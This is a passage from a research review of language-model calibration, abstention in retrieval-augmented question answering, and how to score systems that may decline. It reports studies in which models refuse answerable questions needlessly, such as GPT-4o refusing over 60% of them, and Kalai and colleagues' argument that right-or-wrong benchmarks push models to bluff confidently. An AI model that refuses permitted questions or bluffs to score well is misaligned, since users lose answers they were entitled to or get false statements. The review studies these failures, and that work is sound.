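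Agents can also be overconfident about coding tasks. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), agents reviewed finished attempts at coding tasks and estimated the chance that each had succeeded. The GPT agent's average estimate was 73%, but only 35% of the attempts had succeeded. The figures were 77% and 22% for Gemini, and 61% and 27% for Claude. The reviewing agents had read-only access so that they couldn't see the test results. They therefore lacked some of the feedback that makes code a better check than search, according to Xuan and colleagues.

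### Early comparisons with and without search

The belief that browsing harms calibration goes back to two papers published in the same month of 2025, OpenAI's *BrowseComp* and a Chinese counterpart, *BrowseComp-ZH*. For *BrowseComp-ZH*, Zhou, Leon and colleagues (2025) wrote 289 questions about material on the Chinese web. DeepSeek-R1's calibration error was 59% without search and 65% with it, a rise they say matches the trend in *BrowseComp*. Their calibration error is ECE expressed as a percentage, with five bins instead of the usual ten.

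DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 23.2% to 7.6% when it could search. If it was overconfident in every confidence bin, its average confidence was its accuracy plus its calibration error, or about 82% without search and 73% with it. Its calibration would then have worsened because it made more mistakes, even though it became less confident. In Xuan and colleagues' pilot, both confidence and accuracy rose.

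DeepSeek's other model, DeepSeek-V3, showed the opposite pattern. Its calibration error was 72% without search, while the standard mode of DeepSeek's search product, which presumably ran the same model, had an error of 66%. Neither comparison provides much evidence about agents, because the product searched only once per question, which is closer to fixed retrieval.

Products that searched repeatedly varied widely in calibration. OpenAI's Deep Research had the highest accuracy, 42.9%, and a calibration error of 9%. The calibration error was 53% for Perplexity's research mode and 61% for Doubao's deep search. Zhou, Leon and colleagues didn't test these products with search switched off, so the differences could come from the underlying models.

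### Frontier agents in 2026

Two sets of hard questions from June 2026 were used to measure the calibration of newer agents. For *LoHoSearch*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) generated 544 questions from the links between Wikipedia pages and removed those that an agent running DeepSeek-V3.2 could answer repeatedly. K-BrowseComp has 300 human-written questions about Korean subjects and allowed each agent ten searches per question. Both studies report calibration error the same way BrowseComp-ZH does.

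| Agent | LoHoSearch: accuracy | LoHoSearch: calibration error | K-BrowseComp: accuracy | K-BrowseComp: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 34.7% | 48% | 45.7% | 31.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 16.0% | 35% | 30.0% | 17.7% |
| GLM-5.1 | 12.8% | 58% | 30.7% | 27.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.6% | 31% | not tested | not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 10.3% | 35% | not tested | not tested |
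| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.3% | 72% | not tested | not tested |

GPT-5.5, the most accurate agent on LoHoSearch, was right more than twice as often as Claude Opus 4.6, but its calibration error was 17 points higher. If all the agents were overconfident in every bin, average confidence was about 83% for GPT-5.5, about 47% for Claude, and about 85% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which answered fewer than one question in seven correctly.

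These errors are high partly because the questions are hard. An agent that is right 15% of the time can be well calibrated only if it gives most of its answers very low confidence. The LoHoSearch figures are also noisy because some agents left out their confidence. Neither study ran the agents without search, so the figures don't show how searching affected their calibration.

Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, used easier questions and changed how much searching the agents had to do. In September 2026, six frontier agents answered 41 questions about finance and insurance, three times each, from a folder of documents. In one condition, the folder held only the documents needed for the answer. In the other, it also held many irrelevant ones. Sánchez reports confidence and accuracy in four bands for two of the agents, from which ECE can be calculated:

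| Agent | Documents in the folder | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Only those needed | 89.4% | 0.05 |
| Claude Fable 5 | All | 77.9% | 0.10 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | Only those needed | 82.9% | 0.16 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | All | 78.9% | 0.19 |

Calibration was slightly worse for both agents when the evidence was harder to find, but with only 41 questions this could be chance. The difference between the agents was larger. When given only the documents they needed, GPT-5.6-sol gave every answer a confidence of at least 90%, averaging 98.5%, while Fable 5 used a wider range. The automatic grader rejected some correct answers because of their wording, such as "$8.4M" where the reference was "$8.4 million", so the agents were probably somewhat less overconfident than measured. Both agents searched a closed folder, and the open web could mislead them in ways the folder did not.

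### Ranking an agent's answers

Despite these errors, search agents' confidence can rank their answers well. Li, Yu and colleagues tested five open models of 27 billion to 1 trillion parameters on BrowseComp, BrowseComp-ZH and Humanity's Last Exam. The confidence stated at the last step had an average AUROC of 0.85, but its ECE was 0.342. Average confidence was 65.0%, while the success rate was 30.8%. This gap equals the ECE, so the agents were overconfident in every bin.

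Confidence was much less useful halfway through a run, when it averaged 77.1%, with an ECE of 0.463 and an AUROC no higher than 0.60. Agents often abandon a line of search, so their confidence at that point may concern an answer they later drop. Final confidence was 15 points higher than the average over the first 70% of the run when the final answer was correct, and 6 points lower when it was wrong. These results don't contradict the pilot study, which compared searching with not searching at all.

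An AUROC of 0.85 is well above the 0.55 to 0.68 that Liu and colleagues found with fixed search results. Their models were much smaller, which may explain part of the gap. The questions may also contribute, because a correct BrowseComp answer must fit several clues, and an agent that finds the answer can check it against them. All five models had a lower AUROC on Humanity's Last Exam, where many questions call for expert reasoning and offer less to check against a web page.

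Other results also suggest that agents' confidence is more useful for ranking answers than as a probability. In *BrowseConf* (2025), DeepSeek-V3.1 was right only 53% of the time when it stated a confidence of 90% to 94%, but its answers with confidence below 70% were almost never right. Zhao and colleagues had DeepSeek-V4-Flash attempt each LoHoSearch question 16 times. Choosing the answer with the highest confidence gave 24.6% accuracy, compared with 9.3% for a single attempt, and worked better than choosing the most common answer.

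### Forecasts and climate statements

The broadest comparison of the same models with and without search uses forecasts. In April 2026, Lee, Mostafa and Shastri (2026), in *TimeSeek*, had ten models estimate the probability of 150 events, such as election results and economic figures, at five dates before each was decided. All the events were the subject of bets on Kalshi, a US exchange. The models couldn't see the market price, and their searches returned only pages from before the forecast date. The score compares the model's Brier score with that of the market price:

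Brier skill score = 1 − (model's Brier score / market's Brier score)

A score of 0 means the model did as well as the market, and a negative score means it did worse. Search improved the overall score of all ten models, by 0.14 to 0.59, but its effect depended on the subject.

| Category | Models that search helped | Average change in skill score |
|---|---|---|
| Economic figures | 10 of 10 | +0.96 |
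| Sports | 10 of 10 | +0.39 |
| Financial markets | 5 of 10 | +0.07 |
| Science and technology | 4 of 10 | −0.03 |
| Politics | 3 of 10 | −0.08 |

The largest loss was GPT-5.2's in politics. Without search, it scored −0.005, almost as well as the market. With search, it scored −0.484, which means its Brier score was 48% higher than the market's. Lee, Mostafa and Shastri suggest that public web pages may contain less of the information that matters in some categories, but they didn't test this. Each category has only 30 events and the results have no confidence intervals, so the small average losses in politics and science could be due to chance.

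The score also exaggerates changes when the market is nearly certain of the outcome, because it divides by the market's Brier score. Lowering a model's Brier score by 0.04 raises its skill score by 0.2 if the market's Brier score is 0.20, but by 0.8 if it is 0.05. This may be one reason search seemed to help most just before the markets closed. Search may also have improved the forecasts' resolution more than their calibration, by helping the models identify which events were likely.

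Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, report a much larger benefit from search, but on a different measure. They used 300 statements from reports by the IPCC, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, whose report authors had labelled each statement as having low, medium, high or very high confidence. The models had to predict the label without being shown it. Search raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on this task from 48.7% to 89.3%.

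Lacombe and colleagues call this calibration because the model's labels came closer to the experts'. But they didn't ask how confident the model was in its own predictions, so the result doesn't show how well calibrated it was. The IPCC reports are also online, with each label printed directly after its statement, so a search could have found the answer. The experiment did not rule this out.

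## When do these models decline to answer, and do they decline the right questions?

A system that can abstain can err by answering when it should have declined, or by declining a question it would have answered correctly, which is needless abstention. Models that answer from documents often make both errors, sometimes in the same test. In the controlled tests below, small models mostly decline when the evidence is plainly missing, but they often answer when a passage supports a wrong answer.

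### Why one abstention rate is not enough

Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, gave several models 115 questions with documents. Human labellers had judged that the documents were enough to answer 63 of the questions but not the other 52. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o each declined 35 questions, so both had an abstention rate of 30%. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

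| Documents | Response | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | Correct | 54 | 52 |
| Sufficient | Declined | 7 | 3 |
| Sufficient | Wrong | 2 | 8 |
| Insufficient | Correct | 5 | 12 |
| Insufficient | Declined | 28 | 32 |
| Insufficient | Wrong | 19 | 8 |

Both models declined 30% of the questions, but when the documents were insufficient, Claude gave more than twice as many wrong answers as GPT-4o. Claude also declined more questions that had sufficient documents (7 versus 3), although that difference could be due to chance.

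Zhou and colleagues divide questions into those a model should answer and those it should refuse, and measure the share it declines in each group. When they group questions by whether the evidence is sufficient to answer them, Claude declined 11% of those it should answer and 54% of those it should refuse, while GPT-4o declined 5% and 62%. A model that declined questions at random would have about the same rate in both groups, so the gap between the rates measures how well a model chooses which questions to decline.

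### What counts as sufficient context?

Joren and colleagues call documents sufficient if some answer to the question is plausible given the information in them. For a question about a birthplace, the documents must point to a place. Judging sufficiency doesn't require knowing the correct answer, so a deployed system can do it.

Rashtchian and Juan (2025), in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, illustrate the difference between sufficient and insufficient passages with a question about the laboratory whose room 404 supposedly gave the "Page Not Found" error its number. A passage that names CERN is sufficient, while one that explains what the error means is relevant but insufficient. Inconclusive text is also insufficient. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" doesn't establish which country Ali lives in, because there is a Paris in Texas, but adding a sentence about Ali's train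 from Paris to Marseille does.

Joren and colleagues used another language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, to label thousands of cases, giving it instructions and one worked example. It agreed with the human labels on 93% of the 115 questions. Checking only whether the documents contained the correct answer matched the human labels on 81%. Gemini labeled the documents sufficient for 77% of the questions in FreshQA, a set about facts that change over time, but for fewer than half of those in HotpotQA and MuSiQue, which require combining several facts.

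Adding documents made the models abstain less. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84.1% to 52%, GPT-4o's from 34.4% to 31.2%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100% to 18.6%. Gemini's 100% comes from FreshQA, where most of the documents were sufficient to answer the questions, so its rate should have fallen sharply. The drops alone therefore don't show that the models became too willing to answer.

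Wrong answers are better evidence of a problem. Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma, an open model with 27 billion parameters, answered 10.2% of questions incorrectly when given no documents and 66.1% when given insufficient ones. The first figure covers all the questions, while the second covers only those whose documents Gemini judged insufficient. Those questions may be harder, but difficulty alone is unlikely to explain so large a rise. Joren and colleagues suggest that any added text makes a model more confident, which fits Liu and colleagues' finding that useless passages can raise confidence.

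Even when the documents were insufficient, the stronger models answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly in the three larger sets. Some were yes/no questions that a model could guess. For others, the model's parametric knowledge supplied the missing information. One question was about which role an actress from the film *Claudine's Return* played in a television comedy, and the documents list the film's actresses but not their television roles. A system that declined every question with insufficient documents would lose these correct answers.

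### Telling the model to decline

An explicit instruction to decline doesn't reliably make models decline the right questions. In *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026) told 12 open models with up to 32 billion parameters to reply "unanswerable" if the documents lacked the answer. Each model received 300 questions with sufficient documents and 300 with insufficient ones. The models answered 40.0% to 99.3% of the questions with insufficient documents and declined 0.3% to 29.7% of those with sufficient ones.

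The insufficient documents were often close to sufficient. In one example, the question is when the director of *Parasite* was born. One passage names Bong Joon-ho as the director and another gives his year of birth. Replacing the second passage with one about an award leaves two relevant passages but no birth year.

The table shows how often eight of the models declined.

| Model | Declined with insufficient documents | Declined with sufficient documents | Difference in points |
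|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 46.3% | 29.7% | 16.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 35.7% | 13.3% | 22.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 44.7% | 16.0% | 28.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 38.7% | 11.3% | 27.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 59.3% | 27.0% | 32.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 51.3% | 11.7% | 39.6 |
| Phi-4 | 60.0% | 18.3% | 41.7 |

The larger Qwen models were better at choosing which questions to decline. The smallest declined nearly as many questions with insufficient documents as the largest, but it also declined almost 30% of the questions with sufficient documents. The gap between the two rates grows from 17 to 40 percentage points across the Qwen models.

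The test has two weaknesses. It limited passages to 1,600 characters, which may have cut the answer out of some documents counted as sufficient. The results also don't show how many of the answers given with insufficient documents were right. A model may give Bong's year of birth correctly even when the documents don't contain it. Chen and colleagues propose detecting missing evidence before the model answers, but their detector made the model answer less often with sufficient documents as well as with insufficient ones.

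*LIT-RAGBench* (2026) found a similar mixture of errors. Most models declined when part of the necessary text was missing, but they often gave unsupported answers to ambiguous questions that general knowledge seemed to cover. Small open models such as Llama-3.1-8B also tended to decline questions they had enough information to answer.

### Recognizing different flaws

Missing information is only one reason to decline. Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *RefusalBench*, tested more than 30 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet, on six kinds of flaw:

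| Flaw | Example |
|---|---|
| Ambiguity | "Bat" could mean an animal or sports equipment |
| Contradiction | A company's revenue is both $10 million and $12 million |
| Missing information | The text doesn't name the chief executive |
| False premise | The question is about a company's "Mars division", which doesn't exist |
| Wrong level of detail | The question asks for a city's average income, but the text gives two people's salaries |
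| No factual answer | The question asks which painting is more beautiful, but the text gives only their sizes |

Language models created the tests by altering questions and texts that leading models had handled correctly. Each flaw came in three levels of severity. The tested models were supposed to resolve a mild flaw and answer, but to decline if it was moderate or severe. They also had to identify the flaw.

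Claude 4 Sonnet had the highest refusal accuracy with a single document, 73.0%, but fell to 36.1% with several documents. DeepSeek-R1 had the highest accuracy with several documents, 47.4%. These figures understate how often the models declined when they should have, because a refusal for the wrong reason counts as an error. With a single document, GPT-4o declined all but 4.3% of the questions it should have refused, but it gave the right reason only 54.1% of the time.

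GPT-4o's caution also led it to refuse over 60% of the answerable questions. The answerable questions all contained a mild flaw, so it would probably refuse fewer questions with clean text. Across the models, the rates of the two errors had a correlation of −0.78, so models that made one error less often tended to make the other more often. Letting Claude reason for longer improved its refusal accuracy by less than one percentage point.

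The models recognized missing information more easily than any other flaw, but they also overused it as an explanation. They gave it in a quarter of all their responses to single documents, and often chose it when the real flaw was ambiguity or the wrong level of detail. Muhamed and colleagues also asked the models how confident they were. Their confidence was poorly calibrated for both refusals and answers, though somewhat better for refusals, with an ECE of 0.226 to 0.519 for refusals and 0.406 to 0.580 for answers.

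### Missing and misleading evidence

A contradiction or a gap is visible in the text, but a single misleading passage may show no flaw at all. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, compared missing evidence with misleading evidence on the same questions. The test set, GRAB-RAG, has 500 questions each from Natural Questions and HotpotQA. Each prompt contains five passages:

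| Condition | Passages | Expected response |
|---|---|---|
| Supportive | Five gold passages, including repeats | Answer |
| Degraded | Three gold passages, including repeats, and two topical ones | Answer |
| Missing | Five topical passages | Decline |
| Misleading | One misleading passage and four topical ones | Decline |

A program made misleading passages by replacing the correct answer in a gold passage with another name, date or number. For example, it changed "Tami Lynn" to "Anne Archer" in a passage about the singer of "I'm Gonna Run Away from You". The program found a usable replacement for 202 Natural Questions items and 330 HotpotQA items.

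Setiawan tested three models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters (Phi-4-mini, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B) under five policies. All five policies included an instruction to answer only from the passages.

- The baseline gave no advice about when to abstain.
- The instruction policy told the model to abstain if the passages didn't contain enough information.
- The reasoning policy asked the model to work out whether the passages were sufficient before deciding.
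- The conflict check started with the instruction policy, then asked the model the same question without passages. If the two answers differed, the system abstained. It kept the first answer if the model had no answer from memory or gave that answer a confidence below 50%.
- The contradiction check also used an answer from memory, but a separate model tested whether any passage contradicted it. If one did, the system abstained.

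The table gives averages over the three models and two question sets. Here, needless abstention is the share of questions the model declined, out of those it answered correctly with supportive passages under the instruction policy.

| Policy | Answered, missing | Answered, misleading | Answered, supportive | Needless abstention, supportive | Needless abstention, degraded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
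| Baseline | 6.2% | 58.2% | 91.7% | 0.2% | 2.2% |
| Instruction | 0.3% | 41.6% | 79.3% | 0.0% | 8.7% |
| Reasoning | 0.0% | 37.8% | 78.5% | 5.3% | 11.5% |
| Conflict check | 0.1% | 13.3% | 33.4% | 49.8% | 55.7% |
| Contradiction check | 0.2% | 14.0% | 54.7% | 31.0% | 51.4% |

With the instruction, no model answered more than 1% of the questions in either set when evidence was missing, counting only questions that also had a misleading version. When the evidence was misleading, the models answered between 13.6% (Phi on HotpotQA) and 74.3% (Llama on Natural Questions). They repeated the false name, date or number in 63% of these answers and gave the correct answer in only 3%. Reasoning about whether the evidence was sufficient reduced the average answer rate only slightly and increased needless abstention.

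The instruction also made models decline some questions that they had answered correctly without it. The needless abstention rate of 0% doesn't reflect this, because it includes only questions that the model answered correctly under that same policy, so the rate with supportive passages must be zero. In 378 cases, a model answered in the baseline, without the instruction, but declined with it. The baseline answer was correct in 173 of these cases, or about 6% of all the questions with supportive passages.

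The conflict check removed about two thirds of the answers to misleading questions, reducing the answer rate from 41.6% to 13.3%. But it also removed more than half of the answers with supportive passages, reducing that rate from 79.3% to 33.4%, so it was only a little more likely to reject the first kind of answer than the second. The contradiction check removed only about a third of the answers with supportive passages. Neither check improved AURC, a measure of how well confidence ranks the responses.

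Both checks failed largely because the models' memories were poor. Without passages, the models correctly answered only 12% of the questions that had misleading versions. When they did answer from memory, their stated confidence averaged 91%, so the 50% cut-off filtered out very few of those answers. If a model remembered the wrong singer, a correct passage about Tami Lynn would look like a conflict.

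An extra test with Llama on Natural Questions supports this explanation. Setiawan replaced the answer from memory with the correct answer, which a real system wouldn't have, and ran the contradiction check again. Needless abstention with supportive passages fell from 30.5% to 1.1%, while the share of misleading questions answered changed little, from 7.4% to 6.9%. With degraded evidence, needless abstention remained at 58.3%. The separate model may have mistaken some topical passages for contradictions, but nobody examined those cases.

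With the instruction, the models answered 63% of the Natural Questions questions with misleading passages, but only 20% of those from HotpotQA. A plausible but untested explanation is that a HotpotQA question usually depends on several linked facts, so changing one name may break the link and make the passage look odd.

Some replacements were also obviously wrong. In a check of 200 misleading passages, 13% were incoherent, including one in which a brewery replaced the Dutch Empire. Excluding these slightly raised the share of questions answered, so they don't explain the models' failure to abstain. But the models were small and compressed to save memory, and the results may not hold for larger ones.

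### Why a sufficiency check misses a wrong passage

The abstention instruction in GRAB-RAG has the model check whether the passages contain enough information. A misleading passage passes this check. For example, a passage with the wrong closing date for the Olympics answers the question as completely as the gold passage, so a stricter version of the check would reject both.

Joren and colleagues deliberately count documents as sufficient even if the answer they contain is wrong. Checking for sufficiency can therefore help find missing information, but it can't establish that an answer is true. Catching a wrong date, for example, requires information from somewhere else, such as the model's memory, another passage or a second search.

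A second passage can reveal the problem. If the prompt contains both dates and nothing shows which is right, the documents contradict each other and no longer count as sufficient, so a sufficiency check could lead the system to abstain. The model's own confidence may barely reflect the contradiction, though, as Han and colleagues found with health questions.

### Declining questions that the model could answer

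Useless passages can cause needless abstention. Zhou and colleagues first asked Qwen2.5-7B each Chinese question repeatedly without passages, and used the results to class the question as known or unknown. They then added ten negative passages. Their percentages correspond to 152 known questions and 148 unknown ones:

| Questions | Passages | Correct | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | None | 119 | 0 | 33 |
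| Known | Ten negative | 22 | 54 | 76 |
| Unknown | None | 1 | 8 | 139 |
| Unknown | Ten negative | 10 | 55 | 83 |

With the negative passages, Qwen declined 36% of the known questions and 37% of the unknown ones, so its abstentions were almost unrelated to whether it could have answered. The passages made it decline too many of the known questions and more than doubled the number it got wrong.

### Can training improve the choice?

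Zhou and colleagues tried two kinds of training. R-tuning uses questions without passages and teaches the model to reply "I don't know" to those it got wrong. In-context fine-tuning puts passages in the training prompts, and they tested four variants:

- With negative passages only, the model learned to answer known questions and decline unknown ones.
- With gold passages only, it learned always to answer.
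- With gold and negative passages together, it also learned always to answer.
- The mixed variant combined the training examples from the first and third variants.

In the table, a right decision is either a correct answer or an abstention on an unknown question. The Brier score includes abstentions.

| Training | Known declined, ten negative | Unknown declined, ten negative | Right decisions, ten negative | Brier score, ten negative | Correct answers, one gold and nine negative |
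|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 37% | 29.0% | 0.325 | 86.3% |
| R-tuning | 68% | 76% | 45.7% | 0.408 | 79.3% |
| Negative only | 27% | 58% | 62.0% | 0.216 | 64.3% |
| Gold only | 0% | 0% | 40.0% | 0.204 | 82.7% |
| Gold and negative | 0% | 0% | 43.0% | 0.189 | 82.0% |
| Mixed | 2% | 10% | 46.0% | 0.217 | 82.7% |

R-tuning increased right decisions mainly by making the model decline far more often. The model also declined more questions needlessly, and it was only slightly more selective than without training. Training with negative passages worked much better when all the passages were useless, because the model declined fewer questions it knew the answer to and more that it didn't.

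When a gold passage was available, this variant's share of correct answers fell to 64.3%, from 86.3% without training. The training had taught the model to decline questions it couldn't answer from memory, and it sometimes declined them even when a passage contained the answer. Such training could therefore make a system less useful if its searches usually succeed.

Better abstention didn't guarantee better calibration either. The variant trained on gold and negative passages together had the best Brier score when all the passages were useless, yet it never declined a question.

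Other attempts at training had similar limits. Joren and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on examples in which "I don't know" replaced a fifth of the answers. On MuSiQue, the model then abstained on about 2% of questions, down from 11.8% before training, and gave more wrong answers. *DeclineCraft* (2026) used 1,000 questions to compare ordinary models with three that other researchers had trained to abstain. The training made the models attempt fewer questions but didn't improve the balance between attempting and abstaining.

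### A two-stage threshold

Zhou and colleagues also compared the usual single threshold on uncertainty with a two-stage rule. Their rule runs the model with and without passages and measures how much its uncertainty U changes:

ΔU = U(with passages) − U(without passages)

The first stage uses thresholds on U without passages and on ΔU to determine whether the model seems able to answer from its own knowledge, from the passages, or from neither. In the first case the system answers without passages, and in the second it answers with them. The second stage applies the usual abstention threshold only in the third case.

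The following results are for questions with ten negative passages.

| Training | Right decisions, one threshold | Right decisions, two stages | Known declined, one threshold | Known declined, two stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.7% | 52.3% | 77.0% | 28.2% |
| Negative only | 67.3% | 72.9% | 46.2% | 17.6% |
| Gold only | 68.3% | 69.7% | 24.3% | 10.6% |

The two-stage rule cut needless abstention by more than half in every case, but for the model trained on gold passages it raised the rate of right decisions by only 1.4 points. This condition favours the method, because the passages never contain the answer and falling back on memory is often a good choice. The rule could fail if a misleading passage lowered the model's uncertainty about a wrong answer, because ΔU would then look much as it does with a gold passage.

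### Do models abstain too little or too much?

These studies disagree partly about what counts as an error. Suppose a model knows that the 2022 Olympics ended on 20 February but receives only the passage about the monobob. Chen and colleagues and Setiawan expect it to decline because the passage lacks the date, so they would count "20 February" as an error. Zhou and colleagues expect it to answer from memory, and *DeclineCraft* also accepts such an answer.

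The choice of standard can change the result considerably. In GRAB-RAG, Llama with the abstention instruction declined all 202 of the paired Natural Questions items when evidence was missing, a perfect score. But it answered 32.7% of them correctly without passages, so by the standard of Zhou and colleagues, about a third of its abstentions were needless.

Both studies expected models to abstain when evidence was missing or insufficient, so the standard can't explain why models almost always declined when evidence was missing in GRAB-RAG but answered at least 40% of the questions with insufficient documents in the 12-model test. One likely reason is that Chen and colleagues often left part of the required evidence in place, which made the gap harder to notice. The reply format may matter too. GRAB-RAG made every reply begin with a choice between "answer" and "abstain", so the model was reminded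 that it could decline even in the baseline, which gave no advice about abstaining. Neither study tested these differences separately.

When a system should decline to answer depends on how people will use it. If a lawyer must be able to trace every statement to a document in the case file, an answer from memory is an error even when it is true. But if someone only wants to know when the Olympics ended, the system should give the date from memory if it knows it.

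## How should a system that may abstain be scored?

Before scoring a system that can decline questions, evaluators must decide how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. That depends on how the system is used, since a false statement in a court filing does far more damage than a wrong date in a pub quiz.

### From a penalty to a threshold

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs k points and an abstention scores 0. If the answer has a probability p of being correct, the expected score for answering is:

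p − k(1 − p)

If a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −k and abstaining scores 0, a system with probability p of being right has an expected score of p − k(1 − p) when it answers. This is above zero when p is greater than k/(1 + k). The system should therefore answer only if p exceeds 0.5 when the penalty k is 1, 0.75 when it is 3, and 0.9 when it is 9. With no penalty, the system should answer every question, however poor its chances.

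Which system scores best can depend on the penalty. The table applies four penalties to Zhou and colleagues' results for Qwen2.5-7B on 300 Chinese questions, each with ten negative passages. The counts are calculated from the published percentages.

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Score, k = 0 | Score, k = 1 | Score, k = 3 | Score, k = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32 | 159 | 109 | 32 | −127 | −445 | −1,399 |
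| R-tuning | 25 | 60 | 215 | 25 | −35 | −155 | −515 |
| Negative only | 100 | 73 | 127 | 100 | 27 | −119 | −557 |
| Gold and negative | 129 | 171 | 0 | 129 | −42 | −384 | −1,410 |

The model that never declines scores highest when wrong answers carry no penalty. The model trained on negative passages scores highest at penalties of 1 and 3, and the R-tuning model does at 9. But all four models score below 0 at penalties of 3 and 9, so a system that declined every question would beat them with a score of 0.

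The quality of the search matters as much as the penalty. When one of the ten passages is gold, the untrained model gets 259 questions right and 41 wrong, and it outscores every trained model at all four penalties. At a penalty of 1, the untrained model would outscore the one trained on negative passages if more than about 71% of a real system's searches found a gold passage, assuming every search resembles one of these two conditions.

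### Tests that reward guessing

Most language model benchmarks penalize a wrong answer no more than an abstention. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade each answer as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which "I don't know" may still score below a fair answer that contains invented facts.

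Under right-or-wrong marking, abstaining is never the best choice, because even a wild guess has some chance of earning the point. Kalai and colleagues note that this also applies to RAG, where a model still gains by guessing whenever the search fails. Suppose the search finds a gold passage for 70 of 100 questions and the model gets all of those right. If it guesses on the other 30 with a 20% chance of success on each, its expected score rises from 70 to 76.

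| | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Score, k = 0 | Score, k = 1 | Score, k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses on the other 30 | 76 | 24 | 0 | 76 | 52 | 4 |
| Declines the other 30 | 70 | 0 | 30 | 70 | 70 | 70 |

A leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy favors guessing over abstaining. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers train their models to do well on such leaderboards and so encourage them to bluff. They show mathematically that the incentive exists, but they don't test how much of the bluffing it causes.

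They propose writing a confidence target t into each question's instructions. The model should answer only if it is more than t confident, since a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. This is the formula above, rearranged, so a target of 0.75 means a penalty of 3 points. (The paper prints 2 in one place, but its formula gives 3.) They want established benchmarks to adopt the rule, including SWE-bench, a test of software repair, because a separate hallucination test would have little influence while the main leaderboards still reward guessing.

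Stating the target also makes comparisons fairer. If the instructions don't give the penalty for a wrong answer, one model may abstain more than another only because it acts as if the penalty were higher. Kalai and colleagues concede that the ideal penalty would reflect real harm, which varies too much between uses for a general test to capture. A bigger problem is that current models may not respond to a stated penalty, as Wang and colleagues' experiment suggests.

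### A fixed threshold or a fixed share?

A rule outside the model can apply the threshold instead, but then the model's stated confidence must fall on the same side of the threshold as the answer's actual chance of being right. Take ten answers, of which five have a 0.8 chance of being right and five a 0.4 chance. If a right answer gains 1 point and a wrong one loses 3, the threshold is 0.75, and the system should give only the first five. If the model overstates the chances as 0.95 and 0.8, all ten answers pass. On average six are right and four wrong, for a score of 6 − 12 = −6.

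Answering only the most confident half of the questions avoids this problem, because it uses only the ranking. The system gives the five answers with confidence 0.95. On average, four of them are right and the score is 4 − 3 = 1.

But a system that answers a fixed share of questions can't answer fewer when the evidence gets worse. If misleading passages leave only three of the ten answers correct, even a perfect ranking puts two wrong answers in the top half, and the score is 3 − 6 = −3. A live system also receives its questions one at a time, so it has to use earlier questions to set a numerical cut-off for "the top half". If the passages then change, the system may answer a different share of the questions at the same cut-off, with different accuracy.

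When nobody knows the right penalty, the threshold rule can be averaged over all of them. To stop large penalties from dominating, let a correct answer earn 1 − t and a wrong one cost t, which keeps the threshold at t. A system answers whenever its confidence p is above t. Averaged over every t from 0 to 1, a correct answer then earns p − p²/2 and a wrong one earns −p²/2. Averaging over all the questions gives:

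average score = ½ × (accuracy − Brier score)

Declining every question scores 0, so a system is worth using by this standard only if its accuracy is higher than its Brier score. On Han and colleagues' health questions, accuracy averaged 0.916 and the Brier score averaged 0.068 when the models had the correct document, which gives a score of 0.42. With only the incorrect document, the averages were 0.425 for accuracy and 0.474 for the Brier score. That gives −0.02, so a user who relied on the models' confidence would have done slightly worse than one who ignored the models.

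### Risk-coverage curves

Researchers often show every possible cut-off in one graph, the risk-coverage curve. It plots coverage against selective risk, which *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) defines as the average error among the cases that the system does not reject. If each answer is either right or wrong, selective risk is 1 minus selective accuracy.

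The area under this curve, AURC, is the average selective risk as the system answers more and more questions, starting with the most confident. For n questions:

AURC = (1/n) × Σₖ (wrong answers among the k most confident) / k

Here is an example with five answers in order of confidence:

| Answers given | Newest answer | Wrong so far | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Correct | 0 | 0 |
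| 3 | Wrong | 1 | 0.33 |
| 4 | Correct | 1 | 0.25 |
| 5 | Wrong | 2 | 0.40 |

The average of the last column, 0.20, is the AURC. Lower is better, but with two wrong answers out of five, it can't reach 0. The best order, with both errors last, gives 0.13, and the worst gives 0.71.

AURC therefore depends on accuracy as well as on the ranking. If the ranking is random, the expected selective risk is the same at every coverage, so AURC is on average equal to the error rate r. For a perfect ranking of many answers, *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (2018) derives this approximation:

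best AURC ≈ r + (1 − r) ln(1 − r)

The average error rates on Han and colleagues' health questions show how much the error rate can affect AURC in retrieval. With the correct document the error rate was 0.084, so a random ranking would have an AURC of 0.08. With the incorrect document it was 0.575, and even a perfect ranking would have an AURC of 0.21. Since a lower AURC is better, comparing the two conditions would favour the random ranking over the perfect one.

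### Corrected versions of AURC

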